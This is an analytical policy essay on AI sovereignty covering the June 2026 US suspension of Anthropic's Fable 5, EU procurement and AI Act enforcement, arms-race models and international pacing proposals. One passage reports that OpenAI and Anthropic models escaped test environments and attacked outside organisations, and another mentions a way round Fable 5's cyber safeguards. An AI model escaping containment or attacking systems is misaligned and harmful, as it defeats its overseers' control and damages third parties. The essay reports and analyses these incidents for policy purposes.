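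Whether the bill is protectionist depends on the provision. A foreign supplier that met the security requirements could still sell at levels 1 and 2. It could not sell at level 4, whatever safeguards it offered, though a defence ministry might have good reason to exclude it. The points for European added value are harder to defend on security grounds, because they reward a company partly for where it does its research, which does not make its service harder to cut off.

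### The suspension, 9 to 30 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it to defend computer systems.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a US export control directive that took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the order suspended access to two models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

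The letter cited national security but gave no specifics about the concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. That information came from a report by Amazon researchers, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic tested the findings and concluded that weaker models already on the market could do the same things, a conclusion in which it had an obvious interest. The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

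On 16 June, while both models were still offline, the European Parliament debated the sovereignty package. According to AK Europa, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told members that Europe must secure its digital independence. The suspension was a timely example, but the Commission had proposed the package before it happened.

Austria proposed hosting Anthropic in the EU. A European office or data centre would not have kept the models available, because an American company must obey an American export order wherever its servers are. Anthropic would probably have had to move its ownership and models out of American jurisdiction, and sending the models abroad might itself have required an export licence.

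The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June. Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners, including foreign ones, when the controls ended on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

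### What the suspension proves

The episode confirms the first premise, that a foreign government can withhold AI a country relies on. Washington ended its allies' access within hours and did not have to give detailed reasons. Export controls gave it the legal means that Farrell and Newman had found missing in 2019. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls.

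A government can also influence what foreign users get when service resumes. Anthropic worked with American officials on a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The change was small and had a plausible safety purpose, but European programmers got a more restrictive product after negotiations in which their governments had no formal part. Nothing in the episode shows American officials reading foreign users' data, though Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to detect misuse, and investigators could request it.

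The evidence for the second premise, that foreign powers may act against a country's interests, is weaker. The order does not look like an attempt to win a bargaining advantage, because its stated reason was misuse of the model, it applied to all foreigners alike, and Anthropic's accounts mention no demand on any foreign government. Still, Washington could harm European users without intending to. It restored access for American organisations first, and as Lutnick explained it, the test for releasing the model to everyone else was American interests.

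A European government worried about the same model might also have suspended it. National control would not guarantee uninterrupted service, but Europeans could challenge the decision in their own courts and vote out the people who made it.

The harm done by the suspension bears on the third premise, that national control is worth its cost. The models had been public for only three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on them. Anthropic did not report in either of its statements how many customers switched or what they switched to. The easiest substitutes were American. Customers could move to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 without changing supplier, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was also on sale. The one Chinese model in Anthropic's tests, Kimi K2.7, matched Fable 5 on the tasks in the Amazon report, but that comparison is too narrow to show that Kimi is an equal replacement. A European company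 that moved from Fable to GPT-5.5 would have got its work done but remained exposed to the next order from Washington.

Losing access was more serious for foreign users of Mythos 5. Anthropic describes the model as better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws, so these users lost a defensive tool that had no equal on the market.

A future suspension could also last longer. In June the order cut off Americans too, which gave the government a domestic reason to settle quickly. Greenberg Traurig advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls that establish their users' nationality. If companies build these controls, the next order could cut off foreigners without affecting American customers.

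### Whether CADA would have helped

A private company in Europe would have lost Fable 5 in June even if CADA had been in force, because the bill's purchasing rules bind only public bodies. A town council using the model through a level 1 service would also have lost it, because level 1 does not require the service to continue when a foreign government objects.

A public hospital that needed level 2 is a harder case, because its provider would have had to prevent foreign disruption and no safeguard could have made Anthropic ignore the directive. A strict auditor would have rejected the service in advance, so the hospital would never have had Fable. A lenient auditor might have approved the service by reasoning that the model lay outside the rules, or the hospital might have used the exception for products with no adequate alternative. Either way, the hospital would not have had access to Fable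 on 13 June.

The hospital might have been better prepared, however, because level 2 requires providers to have a migration plan in case a foreign government restricts the software they use. That plan might not have covered Fable, since the bill excludes AI models. Parliament or the Council could close this gap by requiring a tested substitute for any remotely hosted model. An open-weight model on a European cloud would have kept working throughout the suspension, but hospitals can arrange that without CADA.

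The directive could also affect how the Commission applies the law. To qualify for level 3, American-owned providers need the Commission to find that the United States has no measures to compel disruption or impede the supply of advanced technology. After June that finding would be difficult to defend, even with the order lifted, because the United States still has the legal power it used to issue the order.

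CADA would also give selected European frontier AI projects access to computing power. If one of them succeeded, European users could switch to a frontier model whose developer the American government could not directly order to suspend it. But its developer would probably have trained it on American chips, and the model would have to be good enough to use before the next suspension.

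## Competition between states and common rules for AI since mid-2026

A European or Korean frontier model would protect users if the United States cut off access to its models, but it would also add another state-backed developer to a field whose leaders are already racing each other. The case for national control therefore also depends on what happens when many countries pursue it at once.

### The arms-race objection

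*The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) distinguishes strong AI sovereignty, where every part of the AI stack is domestic, from weak AI sovereignty, where trusted allies control some of it. Frazier objects to the strong form for two reasons. First, governments that treat AI as a security asset steer its development towards approved institutions with close ties to defence, so military projects take money, chips and researchers that could have gone to medicine, climate science or open-source software. Second, each country's defensive programme makes other countries more suspicious, which reduces cooperation and creates the hostility that governments feared.

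Frazier expected countries to move from weak to strong sovereignty as dependence became politically untenable. Few have, since hardly any government is building the full stack. Frazier's claim about military priorities fits some countries better than others. The London think tank Chatham House describes Israel's strategy as highly securitized, but finds that Singapore, India, Indonesia and Thailand mainly want better public services. Frazier also feared for open-source AI, yet the Swiss programme and one of Korea's teams have published their models' weights. Frazier gives examples of crowding out but does not compare budgets, and nobody knows what the same money would have achieved elsewhere.

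Frazier's most practical remedy would leave national programmes in place. Each government would pay a fixed share of its military AI budget, perhaps 5%, into an independent endowment for uses such as health and education. It could do this without a treaty. Frazier also proposes agreements under which countries share AI technology by default and must justify withholding it, but these would require states to give up some of the control they are trying to gain.

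### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of an arms race in which *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

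A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also raises the risk of disaster if the team wins, and it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = µ/(*en*). If that figure exceeds 1, they choose complete safety. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them increases.

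With µ set at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Competition is safest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are, because a team that knows it is weak, or knows a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks.

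More teams can also lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. Weak teams then take the most risks, but a larger field makes it less likely that one of them will win. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

The model assumes a single race with one winner and gives every team the same chance of being strong, which national AI programmes clearly don't have. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends only on its lead over the second team, divided by enmity. A third team further behind doesn't affect that level, because it would have to cut even more safety than the second team to win.

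### How far behind the other programmes are

Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, which leaves 18% for all other countries. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts Europe's share at around 5% and projects roughly the same share in 2031, after a brief rise. According to *The Compute Coalition*, a 2026 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana, which serves Anthropic.

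Korea's new programme will buy 10,000 Nvidia processors. If each performs like Nvidia's B300, they will equal about 25,000 of the older H100 chips. That is about 0.15% of the world total of 17.1 million in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

China is closer, but hardware is holding it back. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the power supply of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, and from that its number of chips. The estimate ranges from 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents. The site is probably one of China's largest, yet it has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Smuggled chips narrow the national gap somewhat, and by Epoch AI's median estimate they made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025. According to *Beijing's AI ambitions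 are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind their competitors.

The pressure to cut corners on safety comes mainly from rivalry among American companies, and secondarily from competition with China. Chatham House finds that only the United States and China are trying to dominate the frontier, so a Swiss translation model or an Indian speech model gives OpenAI no reason to skip a safety test.

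Middle powers, the countries with real but limited AI capacity, can still affect the race indirectly. They can supply the leaders with money, land and electricity, as the United Arab Emirates is doing for OpenAI. They also react to the leaders, as Korea did when it planned its larger programme after Anthropic previewed Mythos. This is the kind of escalation Frazier describes, though Korea started from far behind. Talk of AI nationalism could plausibly increase hostility between Washington and Beijing, which would raise *e* for the teams that matter most, but there is little evidence of the size of this effect.

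### The case for several capable states

Defenders of national programmes reply that a world with few AI powers is also dangerous. Five American companies already own most of the world's AI compute. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, reports in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that American and Chinese companies run more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, and that over 150 countries have none. A government that controlled the best models without any rival could dictate terms to everyone else. If several states had capable models, customers could switch suppliers, and no government could write the rules alone.

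This reply conflicts with the racing model. A rival that can restrain the leader by offering an equal product is also close enough to make the leader hurry. Programmes far behind avoid that problem but do little to restrain the leader through competition. They can still give a government experts who understand foreign models, and a fallback if it loses access to those models.

Britain has no leading AI model of its own, but its expertise has given it some influence. Its AI Security Institute tests companies' systems, and the government now offers the institute's help to other countries. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and may not work on more powerful systems. It is harder to show whether this expertise has changed what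 any American developer releases.

Citizens don't necessarily gain power when more governments acquire AI, and Chatham House warns that states can use sovereign AI to automate repression and surveillance.

### What the supplier states offer

The United States has changed its approach to foreign buyers. Under the Biden administration's diffusion rule, as Frazier describes it, 18 close allies could buy American chips more or less freely, most other countries faced caps, and about 25 adversaries could buy almost none. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025. That July, an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, created a programme to sell complete AI packages abroad. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, cloud services, data systems, models, security and applications, and the government can support the ones it selects with loans, guarantees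 and diplomacy.

Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* suggests that Washington would want to move quickly because America's lead gives it a narrow and probably shrinking window to shape how AI spreads.

For a country with few data centres, such a package could bring working AI years earlier than a national programme. But every layer would come from companies under American jurisdiction. A buyer that later wanted a different model might also find its applications and security tools worked only with the original. The order requires bidders to state who would build, own and operate the data centres. A buyer can use that requirement to ask for local operators, its own encryption keys and a contractual right to replace each part separately.

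On 16 October 2026 China published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or research papers, and would simplify licensing for future open-source exports. The commerce ministry says most AI technology will stay freely exportable.

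A ministry that runs a published Chinese model could therefore keep it, but Beijing might restrict its successor. The draft also controls some installations abroad but not remote access. That could push buyers towards hosted services, which a supplier can switch off.

A country could avoid depending on one foreign government by combining an American cloud with a Chinese open model, but it could not spread its chip purchases so easily. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) forecasts that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, so China has few chips to spare for export.

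*Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (Belli, 2026), a Carnegie essay, offers a way to judge such deals. Belli, a law professor in Rio de Janeiro, defines agency as the capacity to make real choices, such as switching providers or setting conditions, while depending on others. Interoperability means common standards that make switching affordable, and openness means that people can reuse and adapt code, models and infrastructure. Under this approach, a government would ask whether a project widens its choices, reduces lock-in and stays open without creating new vulnerabilities. A "national" cloud that only one foreign company can run fails these tests, but an American package with replaceable parts might pass.

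Belli sees limits to two of the three principles. Interoperability is useful only if there is another supplier to switch to. Openness can help dominant companies, which build free components into their own products. A country without skilled engineers also stays dependent even when it uses open software. Belli therefore wants countries to pool their resources, for example through shared computing centres and joint purchasing. He admits that such cooperation is hard to sustain between unequal partners. The proposal resembles managed interdependence but puts more weight on what countries can do together.

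### Governing AI that a state does not own

Belli's idea of agency includes setting conditions for foreign suppliers, and the European Union has the strongest legal tools for doing so. Its AI Act binds any company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, fine providers up to 3% of yearly sales, and restrict a model's access to the market.

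The first big test concerns two American companies. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission sent both companies questions in October, including whether the attacks had affected organisations in the EU, and that both replied. Formal investigations could begin in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Stanciuc, but the Commission had announced none by 6 December.

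Europe could therefore get answers about models it neither owned nor hosted. It is less certain whether it can punish anyone. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests, so lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure of risk assessment. If the exemption covers them, the EU's power would begin when a company sold a model and would not cover dangers that arose earlier in the laboratory.

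Access to the European market gives companies a reason to comply with European rules, but they can also leave the market or delay a product. When Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI blocked the service there, then restored it about four weeks later with new privacy and age controls. Meta, by contrast, released Llama 3.2 in 2024 under a licence that gave people and companies based in the EU no rights to the versions that handle images. A provider will probably stay if its European profits exceed the cost of compliance, and withholding one product costs it less than leaving altogether.

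Tech Policy Press' *Why AI sovereignty depends on interoperability standards* argues that providers may ignore individual states but blocs of middle powers could form markets too large to ignore.

If the Commission imposed its harshest sanction and took a leading American model off the market, European users would lose the service, just as they did in June. The threat would be more credible if they had an adequate substitute, which is why the Portulans Institute proposes a hardware reserve. Without a substitute, the provider can expect its customers to lobby for the model's return.

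### Human oversight and the pace of development

Rules for one market can't control a system that a company develops and uses elsewhere. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement called the Manchester Compact, which he hopes to reach during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the four guardrails it would have. People must be able to notice when AI goes wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. Countries must commit to using AI for good and keeping it from bad actors.

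Burnham wants an international agreement on AI regulation before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Since Britain cannot order American or Chinese developers to comply, it needs their governments to agree. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report on an analysis by Politico, lists American reservations and Chinese ambitions among the obstacles.

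National control could help to enforce an international agreement, because a government with authority over data centres on its soil can admit inspectors and check what companies are running. It can also use that authority to refuse inspections. Governments that see their models as military assets will find outside checks hardest to accept.

In the racing model, teams that know one another's capabilities take more risks in most cases, which is a reason for caution about openness. But the compact calls for developers to disclose risks and incidents, which is different from publishing how close each one is to a breakthrough. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can prevent the trust an agreement depends on.

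Other proposals directly address the speed of AI development. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving the government the power to block risky training and having developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would let leading companies shape the law to suit themselves.

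A law that bound every American developer would ease the pressure on them to outpace their closest rivals, but it would not bind Chinese developers. If Chinese models are nine months behind, a 90-day wait would use up a third of the American lead, and a few such waits could use up all of it unless Chinese developers waited too. Chip shortages might slow China's progress for a time, but a lasting agreement on pace would still have to include China.

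The United States and China host about 82% of the AI compute installed since 2022, which makes such an agreement easier because two governments could cover most of it. Today's national programmes elsewhere are too small to complicate this much. Large new data centres in other countries could complicate it, because a developer facing limits at home might move its training there. The host governments would then have to take part, and whether the limits held would depend on their control over local data centres.

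If Washington had the power to block dangerous training, allies would also depend more on its judgement. A pacing agreement could give allies the formal say they lacked in June by letting their experts examine the evidence and by setting common conditions for lifting a restriction.
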